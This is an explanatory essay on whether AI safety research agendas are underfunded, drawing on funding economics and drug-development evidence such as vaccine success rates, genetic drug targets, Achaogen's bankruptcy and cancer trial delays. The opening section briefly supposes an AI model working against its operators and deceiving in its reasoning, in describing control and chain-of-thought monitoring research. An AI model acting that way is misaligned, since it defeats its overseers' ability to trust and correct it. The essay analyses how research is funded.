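# Are tractable AI safety research agendas underfunded?

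## What would it mean for a safety agenda to be underfunded?

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) divides the field into four areas: measuring risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in operation, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Most researchers work within a research agenda, which is a line of technical work with a shared problem and method. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a catalogue by the group Arb Research, lists dozens of them. For example, data filtering removes harmful material from the text a model learns from. Work on sparse autoencoders separates a model's internal activity into concepts that a person can interpret. Control research looks for ways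 to get useful work out of a model that may be working against its operators. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on ideas such as agency and optimisation.

AI companies, philanthropists and governments pay for this work. The companies, which develop the most capable general models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ their own safety teams. The *Shallow review* puts more than 500 full-time staff on a single agenda, the training that adjusts a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Companies also supply computing power, which safety teams must share with capability research and customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes in its model that safety gets 5% of a company's computing power. The *AI safety funder bulletin*,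 a running digest of grantmakers, names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the biggest philanthropic funder. One of its grants, worth $36m, sustains the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Governments run bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea.

It is unclear whether these payers divide their money well. One reason to ask is that, in drug development, vaccines have had the best odds of reaching the market, yet few large companies invest in them. Judging whether safety research has the same problem first requires a definition of "underfunded".

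### Importance, tractability, neglectedness

A problem's importance is how much harm solving it would prevent. Its tractability is how much progress extra money or labour would produce. Its neglectedness is how little money and labour it receives now. A funder ultimately wants to know the marginal return, which is the expected benefit of the next dollar spent on an agenda, rather than the average benefit of the dollars already spent.

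The usual way to get from the first three quantities to the marginal return is a product. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, runs as follows:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

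The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, and the intermediate units cancel. Suppose the world spends $20m on a problem, a full solution would prevent $10bn of harm, and doubling the spending would solve a tenth of the problem. The extra $20m would then prevent $1bn of harm, or about $50 for each extra dollar.

Estimates of tractability use different units. 80,000 Hours measures it per doubling of resources, so for an agenda that already receives $100m, tractability means what another $100m would achieve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) instead asked experts about a fixed $10m over two years, and multiplied the answer by importance alone. With a fixed sum, neglectedness needs no separate term, because present spending already affects what the next $10m can buy. Applying 80,000 Hours' neglectedness adjustment to the survey's tractability ratings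 would therefore count neglectedness twice.

The ratings can also conflict. An early scorecard that the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks helped write gives adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs built to fool it, the top mark for importance, the middle mark for tractability and the bottom mark for neglectedness, because many researchers already worked on it. Yet hardly anyone studied the robustness of larger systems, because academics lacked the computing power. So a crowded agenda can contain a neglected one, and whether an agenda looks neglected depends on how broadly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rate higher than broad ones, and that a motivated person could use this to make a problem look more or less pressing.

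Neglect is a good sign only if others have passed over the work for bad reasons. The guide's example is research on ageing, a vast problem with a shortage of researchers, partly because many scientists think it is very hard. Mass immunisation of children, the opposite case, works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pursue it so vigorously that a new donor can probably do more elsewhere.

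### The condition for a good split

Suppose that agenda *i* would be worth V_i if it succeeded, and that spending x_i on it gives a probability of success p_i(x_i). Success here means reaching a stated endpoint, an observable result such as the use of a safety method in a deployed model. The expected benefit of all the agendas together is the sum of V_i × p_i(x_i), and a funder with a fixed budget wants that sum to be as large as possible. If the next dollar would add more to one agenda than the last dollar adds to another, moving a dollar between them raises the total. Such moves run out only when

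V_i × p_i′(x_i) is the same for every agenda that receives money,

where p_i′(x_i) is the increase in the probability of success per extra dollar. An agenda may rightly receive nothing, if even its first dollar would buy less than the last dollar elsewhere. A mismatch is a difference in marginal return that moving money from one agenda to another would reduce, and the underfunded agenda is the one with the higher return.

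The condition treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction in it, as 80,000 Hours does. It also assumes that returns diminish as spending grows. If an agenda yields nothing until it has $50m worth of equipment, comparing marginal returns will mislead the funder, who has to compare whole budgets instead.

Two hypothetical agendas, A and B, are equally valuable, and each has probability p(x) = 1 − exp(−x/c) of succeeding after x dollars are spent. This curve arises if every dollar has the same small chance of solving a problem that is still unsolved. The constant c represents difficulty, and spending c dollars gives a 63% chance of success. It is $10m for the easy agenda, A, and $100m for the hard agenda, B. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, exp(−x/c)/c.

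| Agenda | Spending | Chance of success | Average return per $1m | Marginal return per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (c = $10m) | $30m | 95% | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| B (c = $100m) | $10m | 9.5% | 0.95 points | 0.9 points |
| A after a cut | $5m | 39% | 7.9 points | 6 points |

A is almost sure to succeed with $30m, so the next million would do more good in B. The best split of the combined $40m would give A about $24.6m and B about $15.4m, but this would raise the expected number of successes only from 1.05 to 1.06.

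If A's spending were cut to $5m, its chance of success would fall to 39%, but its marginal return would rise to more than six times that of B. If the two agendas had only $15m between them, all of it should go to A, which would raise the expected number of successes from 0.49 to 0.78. A is badly underfunded when its chance of success is 39% and slightly overfunded when it is 95%. A high success rate alone therefore does not show that an agenda is underfunded, since the rate may be high only because the agenda has already received enough money.

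The result also depends on assuming that A and B are equally valuable. At the original spending, the next dollar does more good in B only if A is worth less than about 1.8 times as much as B. People can easily disagree by more than that about how much worse one harm is than another.

A funder who judges by track record sees the average return, not the marginal one, and at the original spending, A's average return is more than three times B's. Rules of thumb for awarding grants can go wrong in a similar way. *Theoretical research without projects* (2018) models how a fixed budget is divided among research units with different productivity curves, and shows that familiar grant rules do not, in general, maximize research output. In the model, when each unit's funding is capped, one of the suboptimal schemes still produces at least half of the best possible output.

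For real agendas, c is unknown. In a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that for problems of unknown difficulty, expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. Cotton-Barratt's formula for the value of the next dollar is then kB/z, where B is the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, z is the total spent so far and k is a constant for tractability. This is the same three-part product as before, derived differently. Returns also diminish more gently than on the exponential curve in the example, where A's marginal return halves with every further $7m.

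In its simplest version, Cotton-Barratt's measure of tractability, k, equals the probability of eventual success divided by the logarithm of the factor by which spending might have to grow. If one problem might need 10 times the money spent to date and another 1,000 times, and both are equally likely to be solved eventually, their tractability differs only by a factor of three. Spending on different agendas can differ by much more. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness, except where a problem is probably impossible or certain to take a very long time. If AI safety problems behave like this, how crowded an agenda is will often matter more than how feasible it looks.

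The field as a whole may also be too small. Casper and Mindermann make this complaint when they write that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. This is a separate problem from how money is split between agendas, because a field could divide its money perfectly and still have far too little. Cotton-Barratt's benchmark for the total is that a lone funder should keep spending until the benefit of an extra dollar now no longer exceeds the interest from waiting a year. At 3% interest and a plausible value of k, that point comes when total spending to date is about twice the benefit that a solution would produce in a year.

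### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who complain that safety research neglects feasible work may mean that too little money goes to tractable work, to unglamorous work, or to work with no commercial use. Each claim needs its own evidence and would call for a different remedy.

The equal-return condition directly tests the claim about tractable work. The claim holds if the agendas where extra money would buy the most progress, weighted by importance, are not the ones that attract the money. Agenda A shows why a good record is not enough to establish this. The agenda must also lack money for research, rather than something else. On protecting children from AI-made abuse imagery, Casper and Mindermann describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that users can remove from a model. Even if research of that kind succeeded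 nearly every time, another research grant could achieve little, and a regulator or an industry standard might do more.

Unglamorous work, such as replication, data cleaning and building shared testing tools, earns little scientific prestige or publicity, however useful it is. If it gets too little funding, the likely cause is how researchers and funders give credit, and better jobs for the people who do it might help more than a larger grant budget. O'Brien and colleagues warn that, without a ranking of priorities, money and attention may go to the most visible laboratories and the prevailing paradigms at the expense of less-publicised work that would do more good. That is plausible, but some unglamorous work is also useless. Showing that replication is underfunded therefore takes more than a count of how few people replicate safety experiments. It takes evidence that the next dollar spent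 on replication would do more good than the next dollar spent on something fashionable.

Commercially useless work has low appropriability, meaning that whoever pays for the research can capture little of its social value. A company can expect to capture a good part of the value of making AI agents reliable, since Casper and Mindermann name reliability and security concerns among the leading obstacles to their adoption. It can expect to capture very little from agent foundations. Agent foundations is also risky, while shared testing tools are unglamorous but have an obvious use for companies. The three properties overlap in some agendas but not in others, so evidence for one claim cannot replace evidence for the rest.

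The commercial claim also changes the calculation for funders outside the companies. Philanthropists care about counterfactual value, which is the benefit of funding something minus the benefit that would have occurred without their funding. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if others will keep funding the work until the problem is solved, an extra dollar mainly brings the solution sooner. An extra $1m would bring it about four days sooner for an agenda on which companies spend $100m a year, and six months sooner for one that receives $2m a year, provided that other funders don't change what they give in response.

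## Are the drug areas with the best odds neglected?

The vaccine example is based on *Estimating Probabilities of Success of Vaccine and Other Anti-Infective Therapeutic Development Programs*, a 2020 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lo, Siah and Wong tracked 2,544 vaccine programmes and 6,829 programmes for other infectious-disease drugs, such as antibiotics, between January 2000 and January 2020.

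Before a regulator approves a drug, the developer normally tests it on people in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly check whether people can tolerate the drug safely. Phase 2 trials test whether it works against a particular disease. Phase 3 trials are meant to confirm that result in larger groups and compare the drug with the alternatives. Lo and colleagues defined success as approval in at least one country, and called a programme industry-sponsored if a commercial company took part at any stage.

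| Programmes | Number | Passed phase 1 | Passed phase 2 | Phase 3 to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, industry | 1,838 | 82.5% | 65.4% | 80.1% | 39.6% |
| Other anti-infectives, industry | 3,851 | 65.0% | 64.3% | 51.1% | 16.3% |
| Vaccines, no industry | 706 | 63.3% | 37.3% | 39.8% | 6.8% |
| Other anti-infectives, no industry | 2,978 | 61.0% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 8.2% |

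Industry vaccines reached the market 39.6% of the time, compared with 16.3% for other industry anti-infectives and 11.0% for industry drugs of all kinds. Vaccines and other anti-infectives did about equally well in phase 2, so the vaccines' lead came from phase 1 and, above all, phase 3. When no company was involved, vaccines reached the market 6.8% of the time and other anti-infectives 8.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

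### The path-by-path method

Lo and colleagues counted each pairing of one drug with one disease as a separate programme. A drug that goes into trials against four diseases makes four programmes, even if all four rely on a single phase 1 trial for evidence of safety. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, is a malaria drug that went into COVID-19 trials without a new phase 1. Because programmes can share a phase 1 trial, dividing the number of phase 2 trials by the number of phase 1 trials would not give a success rate. Lo and colleagues instead followed each pair along its own path through the trials, which is why the method is called "path-by-path".

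The records have gaps, and some vaccines skip phase 1 altogether, for instance when a manufacturer puts a new virus into a base that has already proved safe. The method assumes that every programme went through the phases in order. If the databases show a phase 3 trial but no phase 2 trial, the programme gets credit for a successful phase 2. The probability of getting from phase i to a later phase j is then

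PoS_ij = N_j / N_i

where N_i is the number of programmes that reached phase i and are no longer in progress between i and j, and N_j is the number of those that made it to phase j.

A company may drop a drug without announcing it, so the researchers treated a programme as having failed if nothing had followed within 360 days of the end of phase 1, 540 days of the end of phase 2 or 900 days of the end of phase 3. The 900-day limit allows about six months for the company to prepare its application and two years for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide.

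The databases held 1,946 industry vaccine programmes, including 108 still in phase 1 that the table leaves out. Across all phases, 394 programmes were still in progress. Regulators approved 615 of the other 1,552, which gives the 39.6%. Multiplying the three phase rates gives 43.2% instead, because each phase rate leaves out a different set of unfinished programmes.

Counting missing phases as successes greatly raises the success rate here. Only 768 of the 1,946 programmes had a recorded phase 1 trial, and the method counts the other 1,178 as phase 1 successes. Of the 660 programmes whose recorded phase 1 had ended, 339 moved on, a success rate of 51% instead of 82.5%. If those 339 then did as well as other vaccines in phases 2 and 3, about 27% of the 660 would win approval. The 27% figure is the better guide for a funder considering a wholly new vaccine, which can't rely on an older one's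 safety record.

### Evidence of neglect

In MIT News' *How often do vaccine trials hit paydirt?*, Lo says that only four of the top 20 pharmaceutical companies invest heavily in vaccines, considerably fewer than two decades earlier. Lo attributes this to the difficult economics of the business.

There was little work on the outbreaks of those decades. Lo and colleagues found only 45 programmes for treatments other than vaccines for MERS, SARS, Ebola and Zika, and companies took part in just nine. Of the 45, 37 were for Ebola and none were for Zika. None of these treatments had been approved by January 2020. There were 35 vaccine programmes for the same four diseases.

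The wider figures in the study also suggest that effort goes where the odds are poor.

| Therapy area | Industry programmes | Share of total | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 27,600 | 49.9% | 3.9% |
| Autoimmune and inflammatory disease | 6,272 | 11.3% | 13.1% |
| Central nervous system | 6,207 | 11.2% | 11.3% |
| Metabolic and hormonal disease | 4,360 | 7.9% | 16.7% |
| Infectious disease, excluding vaccines | 3,851 | 7.0% | 16.2% |
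| Cardiovascular disease | 3,387 | 6.1% | 21.4% |
| Vaccines for infectious disease | 1,886 | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| Genitourinary disease | 1,103 | 2.0% | 19.3% |
| Eye disease | 697 | 1.3% | 17.6% |

The vaccine figures differ slightly from those above because this table uses broader disease categories. Across the nine areas, those with more programmes tend to have lower success rates. The rank correlation is −0.8, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

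The same pattern could appear even if companies divided their money well, because the average success rate falls as they fund weaker cancer drugs. The drugs also differ in value. If trials cost the same in both areas, a cancer approval would have to be worth about ten times as much as a vaccine approval for the average programmes to be equally worthwhile. A company might well expect that ratio in sales, but it is less plausible for the benefit to society, since vaccination is among the most cost-effective health measures.

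Counting each use of a drug as a separate programme also exaggerates the contrast. A cancer drug tested against a dozen kinds of tumour counts as a dozen programmes, which raises cancer's share of the total and, if only one or two of those uses succeed, lowers cancer's success rate.

Vaccines are not neglected either. *Adopting a logical framework model*, an article on balancing a portfolio of vaccine research, reports that vaccines are the fifth-largest therapy area by sales, at about $30bn a year, and that more than 70 private, nonprofit and public organisations are developing them. Vaccine research can have enough money even if four large companies dominate the market.

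More recent counts show a fall in vaccine trials, but they don't settle whether it will last. In *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report*, Muscara and Noll (2026) counted 208 industry vaccine trials that finished in 2025, down from 288 in 2024. Cancer trials fell only from 1,466 to 1,421. The data came from Citeline, the company whose databases Lo and colleagues had also used. But vaccine trials had risen in each of the two previous years, most other areas also shrank in 2025, and a US government shutdown delayed some of the records.

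### Why other estimates are lower

BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, and its partners estimated far lower odds for vaccines. For 2011–2020, they gave a vaccine entering phase 1 a 9.7% chance of approval, compared with 7.9% for the average drug, according to CPHI Online's trade-press summary, *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*. Vaccines were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to be approved as the average drug, compared with 3.6 times in Lo and colleagues' data.

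BIO's earlier report, for 2006–2015, put the success rate at 16.2% for vaccines and 9.6% for all drugs. It reported higher rates than vaccines for drugs for rare diseases other than cancer (25.3%) and for a class made up largely of reformulations and new combinations of existing drugs (22.6%).

Most of the gap between the two methods comes from phase 2. In BIO's earlier data, 32.9% of vaccines passed it, half the rate that Lo and colleagues found. BIO doesn't fill in missing phases, so a vaccine that first appears in phase 3 adds nothing to its phase 2 rate, whereas the path-by-path method counts that vaccine as a phase 2 success. BIO also requires approval by the FDA, while Lo and colleagues count approval by any country's regulator. Only 76 vaccines finished phase 2 in BIO's earlier data, and the 16.2% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so some of the drop to 9.7% may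 be noise.

The choice of database seems to matter less than the choice of method. *Dynamic Clinical Success Rates for Drugs in the 21st Century* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeated an older analysis of all drugs for 2003–2011 with a public trial registry instead of a commercial database, and found a success rate of 10.0%, compared with 10.4% in the original. The path-by-path method also gives vaccines a high success rate on older data. *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of COVID-19 vaccine development, cites a path-by-path estimate of 33.4% for trials up to October 2015.

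The lowest estimates include an earlier stage of development. *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified* (Pronker, Weenen and colleagues, 2013) puts a vaccine's chance of reaching the market at 6%, counting from the preclinical stage, before any trial in people. It also leaves out vaccines that were already on the market. It covers projects in development between 1998 and 2009 and estimates that the average vaccine takes almost 11 years to develop, so many of the later projects had too little time to reach the market.

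The 1.8% in *Vaccine R&D* (2014) is an almost fourfold decline over five years. That implies a starting figure of about 7%, close to Pronker and colleagues' result, so the study probably also counts from the preclinical stage. The products had also changed. DNA vaccines often failed in phase 1, and therapeutic vaccines, which treat existing illness, succeeded less often than preventive ones.

These two figures are little help in judging whether vaccines have better odds than other drugs, because neither comes with a comparable figure for other drugs counted from the same stage. A funder needs the ratio of vaccines' odds to those of other drugs, and estimates of it range from 1.2 to 3.6. *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* is even less favourable to vaccines, putting their odds at around 11%, on a par with any other drug. Vaccines probably have better odds than the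 average drug, but the lead may be modest.

These numbers all describe the past, and success rates have been falling. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the average new phase 1 drug's chance of approval at 6.7%, based on Citeline data for 2014–2023. The phase 1 success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now use early biological measurements to drop weak drugs before the expensive trials. Zhou and colleagues put the overall success rate at about 5% in recent years.

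Vaccine trials still do well by comparison. Muscara and Noll report that 75.7% of influenza vaccine trials that finished in 2025 met their primary endpoint (the main result a trial sets out to achieve), compared with 64.7% of respiratory vaccine trials and 35.4% of trials for the most common type of lung cancer. But vaccines had the smallest share of early-phase trials of any therapy area, so their trials are not directly comparable with those for cancer. A successful trial is also only a step towards approval. The ranking includes only diseases with at least 25 successful trials, so a disease against which every vaccine failed could not appear in it.

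### Which vaccines have good odds

Lo and colleagues' average success rate of 39.6% covers diseases with very different prospects. Rotavirus vaccines succeeded 78.7% of the time, Japanese encephalitis vaccines 67.6% and rabies vaccines 66.7%. Only 12 of the 27 disease categories had any approved industry vaccine. HIV vaccines are not neglected, but they have the worst record of any large category. There were 181 industry programmes and 144 others, and none of the 280 that had finished won approval.

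Vaccines as a whole receive less effort than their odds would suggest, but the least-studied vaccines have had poor odds. This is evidence against the idea that companies are overlooking good prospects among them. In the 18 categories with fewer than 30 industry programmes each, 17 of 122 finished programmes (14%) won approval, compared with 42% in the other nine categories. The exact rate depends on the cutoff. Yellow fever had exactly 30 programmes, and adding it to the less-studied group raises that group's rate to 22%, still about half the rate elsewhere.

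Biology explains some of this. Kaslow (2020), in *Certainty of success*, describes how a virus's incubation period and how readily it provokes broad, protective immunity may account for much of the past success. By contrast, the tuberculosis bacterium is good at evading human immunity, and animal models mimic the human disease less closely than they do for Ebola, according to *Development of a TB vaccine trial site in Africa*. The odds for a new tuberculosis vaccine are therefore considerably lower than for most diseases. The article adds that these odds reflect a period of limited government and industry effort. Neglect can cause a low success rate as well as result from one, and a table of past approvals can't distinguish between the two.

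Companies also choose which vaccines to start, and they have good reason to pick the ones most likely to work, so a high success rate may partly reflect their caution. Putting a new strain into a proven influenza vaccine is more likely to succeed than making the first vaccine against a parasite, but each counts as one programme. Pronker and colleagues similarly suggest that developers have already made the easiest vaccines.

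The comparison between industry and non-industry programmes also has a selection problem. Lo and colleagues note that promising projects from universities and hospitals often acquire a commercial partner. These projects then count as industry programmes, which leaves the weaker ones in the non-industry group. The gap between 39.6% and 6.8% therefore doesn't measure how much a company's money or skill adds.

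Pooling the two groups avoids that problem. Of all finished programmes, with or without a company, about 31% of vaccines and 13% of other anti-infectives won approval. The vaccines' advantage is as large as before, so it does not come from how the study sorted sponsors. But the pooled rates still reflect which projects people chose to start.

COVID-19 set off a sudden surge of programmes, which offers a hint of how the next vaccine programme, one that companies have so far declined to start, would do. Zhou and colleagues report that most phase 3 trials for the disease failed and lowered the success rate for infectious disease as a whole. This is weak evidence about vaccines in calmer times, because the trials included treatments as well as vaccines and companies were working in a hurry, but it fits the expectation that returns diminish as more programmes enter an area.

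### Drug targets with genetic support

Genetics provides a second test of whether companies neglect drug areas with good odds. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the drug's target. If variants of the gene for that protein affect people's risk of a disease, the target has genetic support for that disease. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compared 29,476 target-disease pairs from drug programmes since 2000 with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. They counted a pair as supported if the target's gene was linked to a trait sufficiently similar to the disease in a standard medical vocabulary. By this measure, 2,166 pairs (7.3%) had genetic support.

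Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to launch as pairs without it. If about 10% of all programmes win approval, roughly 9% of those without genetic support do, and nearly a quarter of those with it. The ratio was highest, at 3.7, when the evidence came from a catalogue of inherited disorders that usually trace to a single gene. In most therapy areas, genetic support helped most in phases 2 and 3, as one would expect if it identifies drugs that work.

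Companies have tested in people only about 1.1% of the genetically supported combinations of drug target and disease. That figure exaggerates the neglect, since drugs can't easily act on most proteins. Minikel and colleagues therefore also looked at 1,147 targets that had at least one supported disease and for which some drug had already reached phase 1. Companies had pursued only 373 (33%) of these targets for a supported disease. Programmes for unsupported diseases outnumbered those for supported ones by 17 to 1.

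Some of that 17 to 1 ratio is expected, because a target may have one or two supported diseases and many unsupported ones. The 774 targets that nobody had tried against any supported disease are harder to explain. Within the group of 1,147 targets, the odds of advancing to a later stage were 82% higher for supported uses. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch than the vaccine figures, because drugs are known to reach the targets in both kinds of use. There is also little sign that companies have changed course, since 4.8% of pairs in active trials had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development.

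The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as genetic support. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support, a figure that presumably includes looser links between gene and disease.

The 2.6 figure is also an average over targets that somebody thought worth taking into trials, so it is affected by the same kind of selection as the vaccine data. In type 2 diabetes, two large studies raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862. Only two of the 645 new genes, or 0.3%, were targets of drugs already on the market, compared with four of 19 genes with evidence from inherited disorders. If a company started a programme for every new genetic association, most of the programmes would fail.

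Researchers found most of the genetic evidence only after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that these backward-looking comparisons leave it unclear how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose its targets. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, partly addressed this by testing whether genetic evidence predicts later successes, and found that evidence from inherited disorders does.

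Some targets are untried partly because the evidence for them is recent. Researchers found most of the supported combinations in the five years before Minikel and colleagues wrote their paper, and programmes that started from a genetic finding have taken 13 years on average to reach their first trial.

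## Why would investors pass over research that usually succeeds?

A company funds a project if it expects to make money, and the chance of success is only one part of that calculation. Expected profit also depends on how much revenue the company can capture, how long it has to wait and what the work costs:

expected profit = p × R ÷ (1 + r)^t − c

Here p is the probability of success, R is the revenue the company captures if the project succeeds, r is the yearly discount rate, t is the wait in years and c is the upfront cost to the company.

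Two hypothetical drug projects show why investors might pass over a likely success for a long shot. The likely success resembles a vaccine, and the long shot resembles a cancer drug. Each would be worth $25bn to society if it worked, but the company would capture 2% of that value from the vaccine and 20% from the cancer drug. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives 2% to 20% as the range for drug companies in general. The discount rate is 10% for both projects.

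| | Likely success | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40% | 5% |
| Revenue captured | $500m | $5bn |
| Wait | 12 years | 6 years |
| Cost | $100m | $100m |
| Expected profit | −$36m | $41m |
| Expected net benefit to society | $3.1bn | $0.6bn |

The company would choose the cancer drug, a long shot, over the vaccine, which is likely to succeed and worth about five times as much to society. A somewhat better chance of success would not change its decision, since the vaccine would need a 63% chance just to break even. Either doubling the captured share to 4% or halving the wait would make the vaccine profitable, but neither change alone would make it as profitable as the cancer drug.

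Budish and colleagues use a more detailed version of this rule, which separates the company's interests from society's. In simplified notation, the company goes ahead if

p × π × M ≥ c,

while the project is worthwhile for society if

p × v × L ≥ c.

A successful product earns the company a profit of π a year while it has no imitators, and it is worth v a year to society. The monopoly lasts M years and the product stays useful for L years, both discounted for delay. The probability of success and the cost are the same for the company and for society. The company therefore passes over worthwhile projects, even those that are likely to succeed, because it captures too little of the yearly value (π is well below v) or because its monopoly covers too little of the product's useful life (M is well below L).

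### Low appropriability and the failure of Achaogen

Achaogen, a small company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, an antibiotic for drug-resistant infections. The FDA approved the drug in June 2018, so it counts as a success under the definition used for the vaccine figures, but Achaogen filed for bankruptcy the following April.

Drug companies normally earn money according to how much they sell. As CIDRAP News' *Achaogen bankruptcy raises worry over antibiotic pipeline* explains, that suits drugs for chronic conditions, but patients take antibiotics only briefly. Doctors also hold a new antibiotic in reserve until the older ones have failed, because heavy use would help bacteria become resistant to it. Much of its value is therefore a kind of insurance for everyone, but the company earns money only when patients use it.

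The price was also low. Achaogen had told investors that a new drug of this kind might justify $15,000 for a course of treatment, but it launched plazomicin at just under $5,000. American hospitals often receive a lump sum for each patient's stay and keep whatever they don't spend, so they have a reason to choose cheap drugs. Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth report in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* that a day's treatment with plazomicin cost $945, compared with $56 for colistin, an older alternative.

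Less than two years before Achaogen went bankrupt, the stock market had valued it at more than $1bn, Blewett, Kocher and Shady (2019) write in *How to Cure the Antibiotic Industry's Profitability Infection*. Blewett and Kocher worked for Venrock, a venture capital firm that had backed Achaogen, and the article argues for more public support for such companies. Achaogen had raised $770m, 71% of it from investors and most of the rest from the US government. In 2014 a financial analyst had forecast US revenues of $63m after its drug plazomicin was approved. Sales of the drug in 2018 came to $0.8m, while the company's general and administrative expenses reached $71m. Buyers paid $16m for its assets.

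Plazomicin also had weaknesses. It belongs to a class of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Achaogen could not recruit enough patients for its trial against the most dangerous resistant bacteria, so the FDA approved the drug only for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no other options. Some observers thought the market had worked properly because Achaogen had not shown that plazomicin was better than existing drugs.

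Wells and colleagues report that, like Achaogen, most small companies behind an antibacterial drug approved by the FDA since 2010 have gone bankrupt or sold out at a loss. Some of those drugs may have been poor, but probably not all of them. Investors were already putting their money elsewhere. Blewett and colleagues cite figures showing that developers of new antimicrobials raised about $600m in venture funding between 2009 and 2013, compared with $4.2bn for cancer companies.

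Appropriability can fall to zero. Budish and colleagues give the example of an expensive trial to test whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. No profit-seeking company would pay for it, because anyone could use the result for free.

### Delay in cancer research

A drug company usually files its patent before it starts testing a drug on people, and a US patent lasts 20 years from filing. Each year of trials therefore uses up a year of monopoly. Suppose that each future year counts for 10% less than the one before, to allow for interest and the risk that a better product comes along. For a company as patient as society, the monopoly's share of the product's useful life is then

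M ÷ L = 1 − 0.9^(20 − t),

where t is the number of years that the trials take. The share is 83% for a three-year trial and 19% for an 18-year trial. US law can restore up to five years of the lost time. If managers are less patient than society, the share falls further.

Both trial lengths come from real prostate cancer studies. A private company ran a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not. Trials usually have to show that a drug extends patients' lives, so they take longer in patients who already live longer.

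Nobody can observe how long it would have taken to develop a drug that no company started, but this link let Budish and colleagues use survival times as a good estimate. They matched US survival records to a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, and compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Cancers that had spread to distant organs had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials. Localised cancers had a survival rate of about 70% and just over 6,000 trials. Only 523 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across all groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the pattern.

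Early cancers might have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood cell counts and similar measures as surrogate endpoints, early results that stand in for survival. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Where patients survive only briefly, so that a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. They should have had more there too if the difference arose because blood cancers are easier to treat.

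Society also benefits from quick results, so a preference for short trials is not necessarily a mistake. The evidence that companies favor them too much comes from a comparison with public funders. A survival rate 10 points higher went with about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The size of the difference between public and private funders is hard to interpret, because public funders may deliberately take on trials that companies leave undone, and about half of all trials in the registry have no sponsor listed.

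The researchers estimate that Americans diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays for cancers other than blood cancers. At $100,000 per year of life, that loss is worth $89bn, with a 95% confidence interval from $7bn to $172bn. This is the total loss from slow trials, and some of it would remain even if companies were as patient as society, since faster trials help everyone. The researchers also can't tell how much of the companies' behaviour comes from patents and how much from impatience.

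### Competition for quick and crowded problems

Rivalry can distort companies' choice of research even if they capture the full value of their inventions. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) begins with two researchers who choose between two problems. Suppose solving the big problem is worth $30m and solving the small one $15m. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 40% chance of solving it. Two researchers on the same problem are equally likely to win, but their combined chance is only 50% because they partly duplicate each other's work.

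| Choice | Expected total value | Expected reward for each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the big problem | $15m | $7.5m each |
| One on each problem | $18m | $12m (big), $6m (small) |

The two researchers would produce more value by working on different problems, but both choose the big one because the reward there is $7.5m each, compared with $6m elsewhere. The researcher who joins a rival on the big problem adds only $3m of value. The other $4.5m of that researcher's reward would otherwise have gone to the rival.

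Patents don't solve this, because they give someone ownership of a solution but not the sole right to work on an unsolved problem. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's larger model, with many problems and researchers who can't switch between them, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the market's. They find that the loss can be far larger when researchers move to another problem after each discovery. Companies then rush to solve the best problems, since leaving one for later would mostly benefit their rivals.

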